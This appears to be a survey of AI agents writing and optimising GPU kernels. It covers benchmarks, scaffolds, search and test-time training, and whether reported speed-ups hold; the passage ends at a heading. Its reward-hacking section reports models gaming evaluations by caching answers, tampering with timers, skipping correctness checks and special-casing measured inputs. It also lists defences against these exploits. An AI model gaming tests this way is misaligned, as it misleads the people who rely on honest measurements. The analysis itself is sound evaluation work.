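Even a compute-bound operation becomes memory-bound if the kernel fetches the same numbers repeatedly. To calculate one entry of the 8,192-by-8,192 product, a kernel needs a row of one matrix and a column of the other, or 32,768 bytes. Fetching them separately for each of the 67 million entries would take about 660 milliseconds. With tiling, the kernel instead fetches 128 rows and 128 columns and calculates all 16,384 entries where they cross, so it uses each fetched number 128 times and the fetching takes about 5 milliseconds in total. Larger tiles, and a cache that lets neighbouring tiles share data, can bring the fetching time below the 1.1 milliseconds that the arithmetic takes. The best tile size depends on the matrices and the chip, so there is usually room to search for a better one.

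Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 halves the memory traffic. It also lets the kernel use special instructions that multiply small blocks of numbers on the chip's fastest matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Fetching the next tile early hides some of the remaining delay.

Models occasionally use a mathematical shortcut as well. One KernelBench problem is to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal, by an ordinary one. PyTorch's version builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab found that a model's kernel ran 13 times as fast because it just scaled each row of the ordinary matrix by one number.

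Ouyang, Mirhoseini and Liang (2025), in *Surprisingly Fast AI-Generated Kernels We Didn’t Mean to Publish (Yet)*, show how these moves add up over many rounds. Their example is a convolution, which slides small filters across a batch of images. PyTorch took 1.41 milliseconds on an Nvidia L40S, and the first generated kernel took 7.02. Two rounds later, a kernel that recast the convolution as a 16-bit matrix multiplication to use the tensor cores took 3.46. Overlapping the fetches with arithmetic did not help. The researchers then intervened by starting a round from a good matrix-multiplication kernel that the system had produced earlier. After that, the system changed its code to store memory positions it had been recalculating, which brought the time down to 1.91 milliseconds and then 1.37.

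The finished kernel was 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's version. Some of the speedup came from switching to 16-bit numbers, since PyTorch's version used 32-bit ones. The benchmark allowed the switch because it accepts errors of up to 0.01.

### Write, compile, test, profile, revise

KernelBench has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences that a kernel could fuse, and 50 whole networks. Each is a PyTorch program, and the model must return a faster replacement. The benchmark's score is the share of problems for which the new code is correct and has a speed-up above some threshold *p*:

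$$\text{fast}_p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i\ \text{and}\ \text{speedup}_i>p\right)$$

With one attempt per problem, the models of early 2025 beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of problems on average. The Scaling Intelligence Lab tried to improve on this by giving models repeated attempts or feedback. With 100 independent attempts, the share of short sequences on which DeepSeek-V3 beat PyTorch rose from 4% to 37%. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, the share rose from 36% to 72% over ten rounds in which it saw its previous code, any error messages and a breakdown of the running time. Neither method made up for a weak model. Llama 3.1 70B gained only a few points from feedback, and DeepSeek-V3 failed all 100 attempts at each of 34 convolution problems.

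Current agents run this loop themselves. In *D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the agent reads the task, writes a kernel, compiles it and submits it to an evaluator, which checks the output and measures how long the kernel takes to run. The agent can also run a profiler, a tool that shows what the chip was doing while the kernel ran. It then revises the code, for up to 350 turns, and the evaluator keeps the fastest correct version.

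Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, timed one run of 40 attempts and found that the language model took 21% of the time, while compiling, running and profiling took the rest. Profiling also doesn't show whether a very different kernel would be faster, so Hari and colleagues had their agent first work out each problem's roofline, the hardware's limit on speed, and moved effort away from problems already close to it. This used 19–43% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and kept at least 95% of the speed-up.

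*KernelShift* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scaffold adds, using kernels for Arm CPUs rather than GPUs. Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote code that ran at 0.58 times the speed of ncnn, an open-source library for running neural networks on phones. With a bare loop that allowed 40 calls to a compiler, an evaluator and a tool for inspecting the compiled code, its code ran at 2.31 times ncnn's speed. Two more elaborate scaffolds raised this only to about 2.6 times.

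The elaborate scaffold could even handicap a weaker model. On kernels from llama.cpp, a program for running language models locally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 1.92 times the speed of the existing code in the bare loop and 1.24 times in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Raising Sonnet's limit from 40 calls to 100 added 23–25%, mostly because the model restructured a few kernels between calls 40 and 60.

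The best scaffold also depends on the problem. *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) compared four set-ups on 30 KernelBench problems, all with the same small open model. Prompts that included profiler output did best overall, but only a team of four agents solved any of the problems that required fusing several operations.

### Search, training, and training on one problem

Evolutionary search can produce very good kernels, but most attempts fail. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system, AVO, explored more than 500 directions in seven days and kept 40 versions. The result was up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, part of a series of expert-written kernels for attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others.

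Such searches tend to stay close to their first design. Ouyang and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the models describe new ideas in words before writing code. Their scaffold turned each idea into several kernels and started the next round from the fastest.

Reinforcement learning on kernel tasks uses computing power in advance to train a model on many different problems. The developer does this once, and each new kernel should then need fewer attempts. Examples include CUDA-L1 and Kevin, a model with 32 billion parameters. According to Oliaro and colleagues, models trained this way for a fixed loop are competitive on single operations but fail on fused ones.

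Test-time training also changes the model's weights, but for a single problem. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called TTT-Discover. It started from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and ran for 50 steps. At each step the model wrote 512 kernels in eight groups of 64, each group starting from one earlier kernel. TTT-Discover then timed all the kernels and adjusted the weights. A run cost about $500.

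Ordinary reinforcement learning suits this job badly because it raises the average reward, and here only the best kernel matters. With a reward of one divided by the running time, a kernel that takes 1,900 microseconds scores barely more than one that takes 2,000, even if the improvement needed a new idea. TTT-Discover instead maximises

$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where *R* is the reward and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose one kernel has a reward of 2 and another a reward of 1. Under the ordinary objective, the better one counts twice as much. With β = 3, it counts about 20 times as much. TTT-Discover chooses β afresh for each starting kernel, because a value that works early in training does badly later on.

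Yuksekgonul and colleagues also switched parts of the method off. These are the best times, in microseconds on an H100, from runs of 25,600 attempts each:

| | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts start from earlier kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Weights trained | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Only the combination beat the best human time of 1,371 microseconds. Training barely helped when every attempt started from scratch, and it helped only slightly more with the ordinary objective, which gave 1,986 microseconds even when attempts built on earlier kernels. Each figure comes from one run, but most of the differences between them are large.

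At the end of a run, the researchers keep the kernel and no longer need the model. They weren't trying to make the model better at writing other kernels. The method also worked, with few changes, on problems in mathematics, competitive programming and biology, although all of these had a numerical score too.

### Results since 2024

RE-Bench, which METR created in 2024, tests whether AI agents can do a day's work in machine-learning engineering. On its one kernel problem, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat all nine human experts, although most of the agents' attempts scored near zero. When a checker picks out the best attempt, the failed ones have little effect on the final result.

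Later results are hard to compare, mainly because their baselines differ so much. For example, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* that one kernel was 1,101 times as fast as PyTorch but 21 times as fast as the version in FlashInfer, a library of specialised kernels. The table uses the stronger baseline.

| Work | Hardware | Baseline | Budget | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
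| METR, February 2025 | H100 | PyTorch | up to 300 attempts per problem | 1.81 on average |
| Ouyang and colleagues, May 2025 | L40S | PyTorch | at least five rounds of search | 1.01 to 4.84 on five kernels |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues, January 2026 | H100 | best human contest entry | 25,600 attempts, about $500 | 1.18 |
| Hari and colleagues, 2026 | H100 | PyTorch | same number of attempts with and without aids | 0.40 without aids, 1.56 with them |
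| Luo and colleagues, August 2026 | B200 | FlashInfer | 1.9 billion tokens | 2.0 to 21 on three kernels |
| Li and colleagues, October 2026 | B200 | same models without expert hints | 350 turns per problem | 1.47 on average |
| Huang and colleagues, November 2026 | Graviton3 CPU | experts' code from four sources | 40 tool calls per kernel | 0.70 to 2.74 |
| Oliaro and colleagues, November 2026 | H200 and B200 | FlashAttention-3 and -4 | 11,500 tool calls, 162 human messages | 1.16 and 1.46 |

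METR's staff spent about four engineer-weeks on their study. They built the scaffold, gave the models programming manuals, removed 45 flawed problems and added 14 based on recent AI systems such as DeepSeek-V3. The agents cost up to $35 each, and the savings from a faster kernel covered its cost after an average of 27 hours of use on an H100. But the starting code was plain PyTorch that no expert had tuned. METR's agents failed when asked to adapt FlashAttention-2 to new constraints.

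In Ouyang and colleagues' work, the speedup depended heavily on the operation. Their kernel for multiplying 4,096-by-4,096 matrices only just matched PyTorch's speed, while their kernel for layer normalisation, a memory-bound step that rescales a layer's outputs, was 4.84 times as fast as PyTorch's.

TTT-Discover had a harder baseline, the best human entry in a contest already run by GPU Mode, a community of kernel programmers. The contest problem, TriMul, comes from software that predicts protein shapes. The contest supplied the tests and the timing program, and the researchers supplied an unoptimised starting kernel. TTT-Discover's kernel took 1,161 microseconds on an H100, 15% less than the best human entry. The paper reports an improvement of more than 15% on all four chips tested, but its figures for the B200 show a 12% reduction in time.

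The contest's organisers reviewed the code and judged its strategy similar to that of the best human entries, but better executed. The kernel fuses the many small steps around the large matrix multiplication, stores intermediate results in 16 bits, and uses Nvidia's standard library for the multiplication itself. Its advantage over the experts' kernels therefore came from reducing memory traffic, not from faster matrix multiplication. The organisers also warned that 16-bit storage might cause numerical problems in full workloads. On a second contest problem, which concerned attention, TTT-Discover did no better than the best human entry.

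Others soon reported faster TriMul kernels. In February, *K-Search* (2026) reported a time of 1,030 microseconds on an H100. In June, *EurekAgent* (2026) reported a kernel about 10.8% better than TTT-Discover's on an A100, after timing both on the same machine. Small differences between separately published times are weak evidence that one kernel is faster. When *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) timed TTT-Discover's released kernel on its own set-up, the kernel took 1,262 microseconds instead of 1,161. This difference is most of the size of the improvement that *K-Search* claims. The paper's own method, which trains a smaller model at test time, produced a kernel that took 1,129 microseconds on the same set-up as the 1,262-microsecond run.

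Hari and colleagues at Nvidia helped a weak model, GPT-5-mini, by giving it less code to write. The model's own low-level code usually compiled, but it ran at only 0.40 times the speed of PyTorch. They designed a small special-purpose language for stating the main choices, such as the tile size, the number format and which steps to fuse. A typical kernel takes 10 to 20 lines, and a compiler rejects invalid combinations and writes the low-level code. With the same number of attempts, GPT-5-mini reached 1.27 times PyTorch's speed using this language, and 1.56 times when it also had the roofline guidance.

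The larger GPT-5 reached 2.07 with both aids, but the language helped the weakest model most. Much of GPT-5-mini's trouble had therefore been in turning its ideas into correct, efficient code rather than in coming up with them. The team also filtered out kernels that skipped part of the work, which would have inflated the reported speed-ups by up to 1.9 times.

Luo and colleagues used a team of agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, and neither wrote nor reviewed any kernel code themselves. One agent planned, several wrote code in parallel, another merged the best changes, and others ran the profiler or searched the web. The largest gain was on a kernel that picks the 2,048 most relevant pieces of text, and it came partly from a shortcut. In 69 of the 128 test cases, the text had no more than 2,048 pieces, so the kernel had to pick all of them and could skip the scoring.

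The agents' kernel for mixture-of-experts layers, which send each piece of text through only a few parts of the network, was officially 1.71 times as fast as FlashInfer's. The best entry in the contest's track for people working with agents was 1.68 times as fast. But people had to redirect the agents, which kept making small changes after progress had stopped, wrongly attributed unrelated bugs to good ideas, and missed useful examples on the web.

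Li and colleagues tested the effect of such expert help by giving agents written hints about how experts had designed each kernel, but no expert code. For example, one task applies five successive updates to a matrix of 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns. The hint explains that most of the work can be done on 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, so the kernel has to update the large matrix only twice. Across 26 tasks, the hints made the kernels of three leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, 47% faster on average. These models could evidently build better designs than they found on their own, although all five models in the study left parts of the suggested designs unimplemented.

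The quality of the existing code matters just as much. Across the 79 kernels that Huang and colleagues compared on one chip, agents gained most where the expert code was weakest. For one normalisation step in llama.cpp, the existing kernel was only 1.3 times as fast as simple unoptimised code, and the agents' kernels were typically six times as fast as the existing one. For matrix products with compressed weights, the existing code was 25–29 times as fast as the simple version, and the agents' kernels ran at only 0.57–0.69 times the speed of the existing code. No system matched the average speed of Arm's hand-tuned kernels.

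Oliaro and colleagues tried to optimise some of the most carefully tuned kernels. They first built an autonomous agent with a profiler, documentation, a list of 16 optimisation techniques and a memory of past lessons. It made 133 attempts over 62 hours and reached half the speed of FlashAttention-3. Nearly all the progress came in the first 35 attempts, and the later ones only adjusted the same design. The agent's notes recorded limits that FlashAttention-3 does not have.

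The team then tried a general coding agent with a simple evaluator and a person who asked it questions. On the same 26 test cases, it reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed. The questions prompted measurements that the agent could have made at any time. When asked which cases were lowering the average, it found that three sizes were still running on slow fallback code, and fixing this raised its score from 0.44 to 0.96 in four hours. Another question led it to look outside the kernel, where it found an unnecessary step that added a few microseconds to every call.

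The comparison is imperfect because there was only one run of each kind, and the questioned agent had already spent two days on a similar kernel. The person asking the questions also had expertise in computer systems. The final kernels' leads are smaller, at 10% and 7%, when measured against the fastest available alternative in each case, often Nvidia's own library, instead of FlashAttention-3 and -4. Still, an agent wrote all 13,800 lines of these two kernels about eighteen months after early 2025, when METR's agents could not adapt FlashAttention-2.

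## Are the reported kernel speed-ups real, and do they hold in other conditions?

A reported speed-up can mislead if the old program is slower than it needs to be, if the new one skips part of the work, or if the gain doesn't carry over to other inputs. Researchers have checked language models' kernels for all three problems, and many of the reported speed-ups shrank, a few of them drastically. But in the most direct test so far, 70% of the winning kernels also beat the starting code on a setting that wasn't used to tune them.

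### Slow baselines

KernelBench normally times PyTorch with 32-bit numbers at full precision. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can do the same matrix multiplication much faster by rounding the inputs to a shorter format, TF32, which the tensor cores can handle. Programmers can turn this on with one line of code and usually lose little accuracy. If TF32 is off in the baseline, a model can appear to beat PyTorch just by calling Nvidia's standard multiplication library with TF32 on.

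*KernelBench-Verified*, a re-test led by researchers at Meta, turned the setting on and checked the kernels more strictly. Seven models wrote five kernels for each problem without any feedback, and the researchers kept the fastest correct one. The average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 to 0.88, and no model averaged above 1.

Most of the drop came from the new baseline. On short sequences of operations, the new baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the stricter checks lowered it by only another 0.03. On single operations, many of which involve no matrix multiplication, the stricter checks cut the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then cut it to 0.90.

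Kernels with an average speed-up below 1 can still be useful, since a user can keep the faster ones and discard the rest. GPT-5.5's kernels were faster than PyTorch's on 53% of the problems. Its kernel for GELU, a function that networks apply to each number separately, was 8.5 times as fast because PyTorch ran seven small kernels where one was enough.

The figure of 0.88 also understates what the model can do. A kernel that keeps full 32-bit precision is now compared with a baseline that doesn't, and the models received the standard prompt, which was written for the old comparison. In one problem, a matrix multiplication and four small steps, GPT-5.5's kernel ran at 0.21 times PyTorch's speed, probably because the kernel's own multiplication ran at full precision. The paper's main explanation is that fusing the other steps saves little because the multiplication takes most of the time, which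 it estimates at 0.8 of the 0.95 milliseconds. That could explain a small gain, but not a fivefold slowdown.

The researchers repeated the test with 16-bit numbers, for which PyTorch uses the tensor cores by default. GPT-5.5 reached 1.70 on the same problem and averaged 1.63 on the short sequences, although fewer of its kernels were correct (84.5%, compared with 99%). The fall from 1.43 to 0.88 therefore mainly reflects the test. It also shows, as described above, that the model's real gains come from fusion, not from faster matrix multiplication.

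PyTorch's compiler, which neither comparison used, makes the baseline even stronger. Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *LLM4LLM*, using kernels that the model GLM-5 wrote inside their scaffold. The kernels beat PyTorch on 97 of 100 short sequences with the compiler off and on 76 with it on.

Another option is to measure a kernel against the hardware. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, estimate the shortest possible time $T_{\text{SOL}}$ for each problem with a roofline calculation. ("SOL" stands for "speed of light", engineers' slang for the hardware's limit.) If the baseline takes $T_b$ and the new kernel $T_k$, the kernel's score is

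$$S=\frac{T_b-T_{\text{SOL}}}{(T_k-T_{\text{SOL}})+(T_b-T_{\text{SOL}})}.$$

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67.

Lin and colleagues at Nvidia ran agents on 235 problems taken from 124 AI models. The median score was 0.73, equivalent to closing about 63% of the gap between PyTorch and the limit. A kernel's speed-up over PyTorch was almost uncorrelated with how far it still was from the limit (the correlation was 0.10). Among kernels with a threefold speed-up, some had closed less than 20% of the gap and others more than 80%, since a large speed-up often just means that the PyTorch version was poor.

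### Averages

Suppose five kernels have speed-ups of 0.5, 0.8, 1, 1.25 and 2. Their arithmetic mean is 1.11, which suggests a gain, although each kernel that is faster than its baseline has a counterpart that is slower by the same factor. The geometric mean treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite:

$$\left(s_1 s_2\cdots s_n\right)^{1/n}=(0.5\times0.8\times1\times1.25\times2)^{1/5}=1.$$

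If the last speed-up were 20 instead of 2, the arithmetic mean would jump to 4.71, while the geometric mean would rise to 1.58 and the median would stay at 1. The geometric mean is much less sensitive to an outlier than the arithmetic mean, but an extreme one still moves it.

None of these averages measures how much time a user saves. If each of the five baselines takes one millisecond, the new kernels take 2, 1.25, 1, 0.8 and 0.05 milliseconds. Replacing all five baselines would raise the total from 5 milliseconds to 5.1, even though the average speed-up is 4.71. Using only the two new kernels that are faster than their baselines would lower the total to 3.85 milliseconds.

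Real results can be just as skewed. With GLM-5, Zeng and colleagues report an arithmetic mean speed-up of 22.2 on the 100 short sequences, a geometric mean of 2.7 and a median of 1.7. The arithmetic mean is more than ten times the median, so on its own it greatly overstates the gain on a typical problem.

The kernel with the largest speed-up in the previous section, 1,101 times as fast as PyTorch, also had widely varying results. Its speed-ups ranged from 107 to 5,366 times across Luo and colleagues' 128 test cases, and the highest came from cases where the kernel could skip the scoring.

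### Reward hacking

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced speed-ups of 10 to 100 times from its AI CUDA Engineer, which *JustGoal* (2026), a later paper on kernel agents, classes as evolutionary search. Programmers who tried the kernels found that some were slower than PyTorch. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Zeng and colleagues list a geometric mean speed-up of 1.21 times for the system's later results on KernelBench's short sequences of operations.

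The problem persists with better models. In early runs of Luo and colleagues' study, agents reported speed-ups above 1,000× for the mixture-of-experts kernel, whose accepted figure is 93×. The timing program reused the same inputs at the same memory addresses, so the agents' code could store its answer the first time and return the stored copy afterwards. It passed the correctness check while doing almost no work. The team then changed every agent's instructions to ban such caching and any other shortcut tied to particular test samples.

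*KernelBench-Verified* describes a simpler trick. One problem asks for a kernel that replaces negative numbers with zero, but the standard test inputs contain no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote code that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the size used in the test, which gave an apparent 374-fold speed-up. The shortcut is unlikely to be a bug, because the code ran a correct kernel for every other size.

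The stricter checks catch this by also running each kernel on the inputs multiplied by −1, by 3 and by 0.01. They also catch unintentional mistakes. GPT-5.5 often calculated a variance, a measure of spread, as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This avoids a pass through memory, but when the two numbers are nearly equal, subtracting them can lose most of the correct digits. One such kernel was accurate to 0.0001 on the standard inputs but off by 0.24 when the inputs were three times as large.

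Lin and colleagues rejected 589 of their agents' submissions, or 14.5%, for reward hacking. These were the main kinds:

| Exploit | How it produces a false result | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden work | The code runs part of the calculation where the timer does not record it | Forbid parallel streams of work, count threads, wait for all work to finish |
| Stored answers | The code saves an answer during the correctness check and returns it during timing | Change inputs and memory addresses between runs, check several random inputs |
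| Tampering | The code replaces the functions that measure time | Verify that the timing functions are still the originals |
| Lower precision | The code calculates with shorter numbers and converts the answer back | Allow smaller errors |

A language model also reads every submission before the code runs, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline. A run time below the hardware limit triggers further inspection, because either the limit is wrong or the kernel is cheating.

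Lower precision was the most common exploit, with 259 cases. But it also gave Ouyang and colleagues' convolution kernel part of its speed-up, and their benchmark allowed it. Lin and colleagues also accept it if the errors stay small enough. Without these cases, the rejection rate falls to about 8%, so the overall rate depends partly on whether a benchmark allows lower precision. Tampering with the timer, with 134 cases, would be against the rules of any reasonable benchmark.

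Other false gains come entirely from flaws in the benchmark. In three KernelBench problems the steps cancel out, so the right answer is always zero. A kernel that returns zeros without calculating anything is correct and can appear 30 to 200 times as fast as PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* drops these problems.

Reward hacking doesn't explain most of the speed-ups that remain after such checks. The same paper had two language models examine 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and manual inspection confirmed that four were hacks, fewer than 1% of the 453. The audit could have missed hacks that only one model noticed. When the researchers hid the test inputs from the kernel-writing model and had it rewrite those four kernels, the hacks disappeared. The tendency to exploit a test comes from the model, but how often it succeeds depends largely on what the test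 reveals and checks.

### Kernels on settings that nobody measured

A kernel can pass every check on the test inputs and still fail on others. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) measured how often this happens with kernels that Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 wrote for an Apple M1 Pro chip. The kernels covered ten scientific tasks, called Metal-Sci after Apple's GPU language Metal, and twelve cryptographic tasks, called Metal-ZK.

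In each run, the scaffold started from a working kernel and asked the model for one new version per round. The scaffold kept the new version only if that version scored higher on a few measured configurations, such as particular grid sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, the final kernel ran once on a configuration that the search had never timed. This could be a new size, a different cryptographic parameter or a different pattern of data.

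Of 65 runs, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster than the starting one on the measured configurations. In 16 of these 53 cases, or 30%, the gain did not carry over. No prompt had told the models to game the test, and the specifications explicitly asked for code that worked for any configuration. These examples show the range of outcomes:

| Task and model | Speed-up, measured | Speed-up, held-out | Reason |
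|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial check, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 | Fast code only for the measured degree |
| 3D Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | Fast code only for measured sizes |
| Binary-field multiplication, Opus 4.7 | 2.10 | 0.34 | A shared routine overloads the chip's registers |
| Table-lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | wrong answer | Slightly wrong constant in untested code |
| Sorting into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 | Method suits evenly spread data |
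| 3D wave simulation, Opus 4.7 | 1.26 | 1.00 | Starting kernel already near the hardware limit |
| Hash chain, Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 17.5 | None: the gain carried over |

Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to code that was fast only in the measured configurations. In the polynomial example, every measured configuration used degree 2, and the held-out configuration used degree 3. Opus wrote a fast path for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left slow general code for everything else. The specification forbade hardcoding such values, and Opus technically complied, because the kernel read the degree at run time and then chose a path.

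Binary-field multiplication failed in a less obvious way. Opus rewrote a routine that the kernel used three times in the measured configuration and 15 times in the held-out one. Fifteen copies did not fit in the chip's fastest storage, so the kernel kept moving data to slower storage and back. Nothing in the code refers to a particular configuration, so a reviewer looking for special cases would find none.

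Two more kernels failed because they gave wrong answers, three because their methods suited the measured sizes or data, and the last two because the chip had no speed left to gain. Ten of the 16 kernels were slower than the starting one, eight of them by 12% or less and two by much more. Four ran at about the starting kernel's speed. For most users, the two that returned wrong answers would be worse than any of the slow ones.

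The 37 successes need the same scrutiny. Opus's kernel for sorting into buckets was 8.36 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured data but only 1.18 times as fast on the held-out data. It still counts as a success because it stayed above 1.05. By contrast, kernels for the table-lookup task were still 4.8 to 27 times as fast when the held-out configuration used a different number system.

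Gallego also proves how little a high score guarantees after a search like this. Suppose the *N* measured configurations are a random sample of those that matter, *B* is the difference between the best and worst possible scores, and the search has received *k* yes-or-no answers about which kernel was better. With probability at least 1 − β, the kernel's measured score exceeds its true average by no more than

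$$r=B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2+\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

With ten rounds, three configurations and 95% confidence, *r* is 1.33*B*. This guarantees nothing, because two scores can never differ by more than *B*. Reducing *r* to 0.1*B* would take about 530 configurations, and more with the detailed feedback that the models received. The formula describes the worst case. Most of the kernels did far better, but only a held-out test could show which ones.

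The test is partly responsible, because its feedback covered only the measured configurations and so rewarded neglect of all others. But the models also responded differently to the same test. Gallego's earlier paper, *Metal-Sci* (2026), describes a sampling task in which Opus and Gemini found the same improvement. Opus wrote code only for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, and its kernel gave wrong answers for the held-out 24. Gemini added general code for all other cases, and its kernel worked. On the Fourier transform, GPT-5.5's kernel fell to 8.5% of the hardware limit at the held-out size, while Opus's and Gemini's reached 42% and 45%.

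The 30% is a rough estimate. If the 53 wins were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 44%. All the wins come from one chip, with one run for each model and task. When Gallego repeated three of Opus's runs, one failure recurred almost exactly, although the new code singled out the measured case in a different way. A second recurred because there was still no speed left to gain on the chip. In the third repeat, Opus didn't find the original improvement.

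### Production workloads

Benchmark designers choose their problems, and the problems that companies actually face may be harder. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, took theirs from live systems at Alibaba with more than 10,000 AI chips. Their benchmark, Atrex-Bench, has 30 operations in 440 combinations of operation and size. Each operation *i* has a weight $w_i$ based on its share of the chips' running time, and the overall score is

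$$S_{\text{agg}}=\sum_i w_i S_i,\qquad S_i=\text{median over sizes of }\frac{T_{\text{roofline}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}.$$

The median covers only the sizes for which the kernel is correct, and an operation with no correct kernel scores zero. The weights matter because five operations account for about 64% of the total. On this measure, GPT-5.5 led six coding agents with 10.7%, followed by Opus 4.7 with 5.9%.

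Yang and colleagues also compared the agents' kernels with the ones Alibaba ran in deployment. On the median operation, Opus's kernels ran at 0.99 times the speed of the deployed ones, GPT-5.5's at 0.85 times, and the other four agents' at 0.12 to 0.33 times. A score of 10.7% therefore doesn't mean that experts' kernels are nine times as fast, and the comparison suggests that they too are far from the roofline on many operations.

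Opus nevertheless did badly on compute-bound operations, where Alibaba spends most of its computing time. Its median there was 0.9% of the roofline, compared with 7.4% for GPT-5.5. On memory-bound operations, Opus's median was 21%. The two models look similar in an unweighted comparison of typical operations.

The test was also designed to be unfamiliar to the agents, which had to write in FlyDSL, a kernel language almost absent from their training data, for a chip that the paper does not name. Several agents mostly avoided the language. Qwen3.7-Max produced correct results for 85% of the sizes, but only 44% of its kernels' running time was in FlyDSL code, because it often called PyTorch or the chip maker's own library instead. A company might be happy with that solution, but it provides little evidence about whether the model can write a kernel.

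Yang and colleagues then gave two of the models, Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.7-Max, a better scaffold with a profiler, 298 example kernels and 244 documents on optimisation. On three operations, these models had previously reached only 0.03 to 0.78 times the speed of the deployed kernels. With the new scaffold, all six of their kernels beat the deployed ones, by 6% to 31%. For one operation, the examples included an existing FlyDSL kernel of the same type, which the agent adapted. Each result comes from a single size and a single timed run, so the smaller leads may not be reliable. Still, the results show that these models can do better than they did in the main test when they have good reference material.

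### Inside a running model

Even a test on production sizes usually runs the kernel on its own. Zeng and colleagues describe a kernel for one layer of an image-recognition network that was much faster than the original in isolation but slowed the whole network. In the isolated test, both kernels fetched their inputs from the GPU's large, slow memory. In the network, those inputs were still in a fast cache because the previous layer had just produced them, so the new kernel's way of fetching data no longer helped.

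Lin and colleagues empty the cache before every timed run. This makes results more consistent and blocks some cheating, but it also recreates the condition that made the isolated test misleading.

Zeng and colleagues describe two other problems that appear only after installation. A kernel may read slightly past the end of its input. In an isolated test, the neighbouring memory is often accessible, so the mistake does no harm, but in the full model it can crash the program. A kernel may also speed up only one stage of a chatbot's work. Attention code that handles many pieces of a prompt at once doesn't help when the model writes its reply one piece at a time.

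Their scaffold therefore installs each promising kernel in the real model and keeps it only if the whole model still works and runs faster. Across ten language models, the geometric-mean speed-up was 3.91 on an A100 and 6.98 on an H100. These gains hold in the installed models, but the baseline was PyTorch without its compiler. The largest gains came from Mamba models, which use an alternative design and have a very slow plain PyTorch version. For the four models of the standard design, from the Qwen and Llama families, the geometric mean works out at 2.17 on the A100 and 2.53 on the H100. Results against experts' attention kernels were mixed, and the experts' kernels were still faster at some sizes.

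### When a narrow kernel is enough

A company whose matrices never change size loses nothing by using a kernel that works well only at that size. *KernelBench-Verified* treats hard-coding the size as a legitimate optimisation, and this can be the source of the speed-up. On one awkwardly sized attention problem, Alibaba's general kernel reached only about 36% of the roofline, while Opus's kernel for that size reached 42%.

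A company that needs kernels for many sizes could also have a model write a separate one for each. Gallego's study contains some evidence that this could work. The specifications for three tasks accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and the models wrote special code for it. That code was fast even though the models received no timings for it. One of Gemini's kernels was 10.4 times as fast as the starting kernel on the measured configurations and 15.7 times as fast on the revealed one.

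When Gallego removed the information and repeated the runs, this special code disappeared. The share of kernels that passed the held-out test hardly changed, but in one case GPT-5.5's speed-up fell from 2.31 to 0.68. The kernels written with the information can't be used to judge how well a kernel handles conditions it wasn't written for, but they show that the models could handle the extra configuration once they knew about it. So at least some of the failures were due to limits of the kernels rather than of the models that wrote them.

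The cost depends on the kernel. At METR's upper figure of $35 per kernel, making one for every combination in Atrex-Bench would cost about $15,000, which is very little for a company with more than 10,000 AI chips. But METR's agents were improving plain PyTorch code, and Luo and colleagues used 1.9 billion tokens on three harder kernels. Someone also has to notice when the workload changes, because Zeng and colleagues say that their kernels need new measurements and checks if prompts, reply lengths or batch sizes change substantially.

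A kernel specialised for certain input sizes needs a safe way to handle others. Zeng and colleagues' code checks the input's size each time it runs and returns to the original program if no special kernel covers it, so an unexpected size loses the speed-up but does not produce a wrong answer. Developers can also check for failures on other sizes before installing a kernel. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* describes an optional tool that tests an optimised kernel on sizes the agent did not see, but users have to start it by hand.

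## Do models that are good at these tasks get better at other tasks too?

Running a kernel on new sizes shows how robust the code is, but not whether the model that wrote it has improved at anything. In an ordinary scaffold the weights stay fixed, so Gemini did not change when AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method. A discovery can affect other tasks only if someone trains a model on the search or on similar problems.

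### Training on a search

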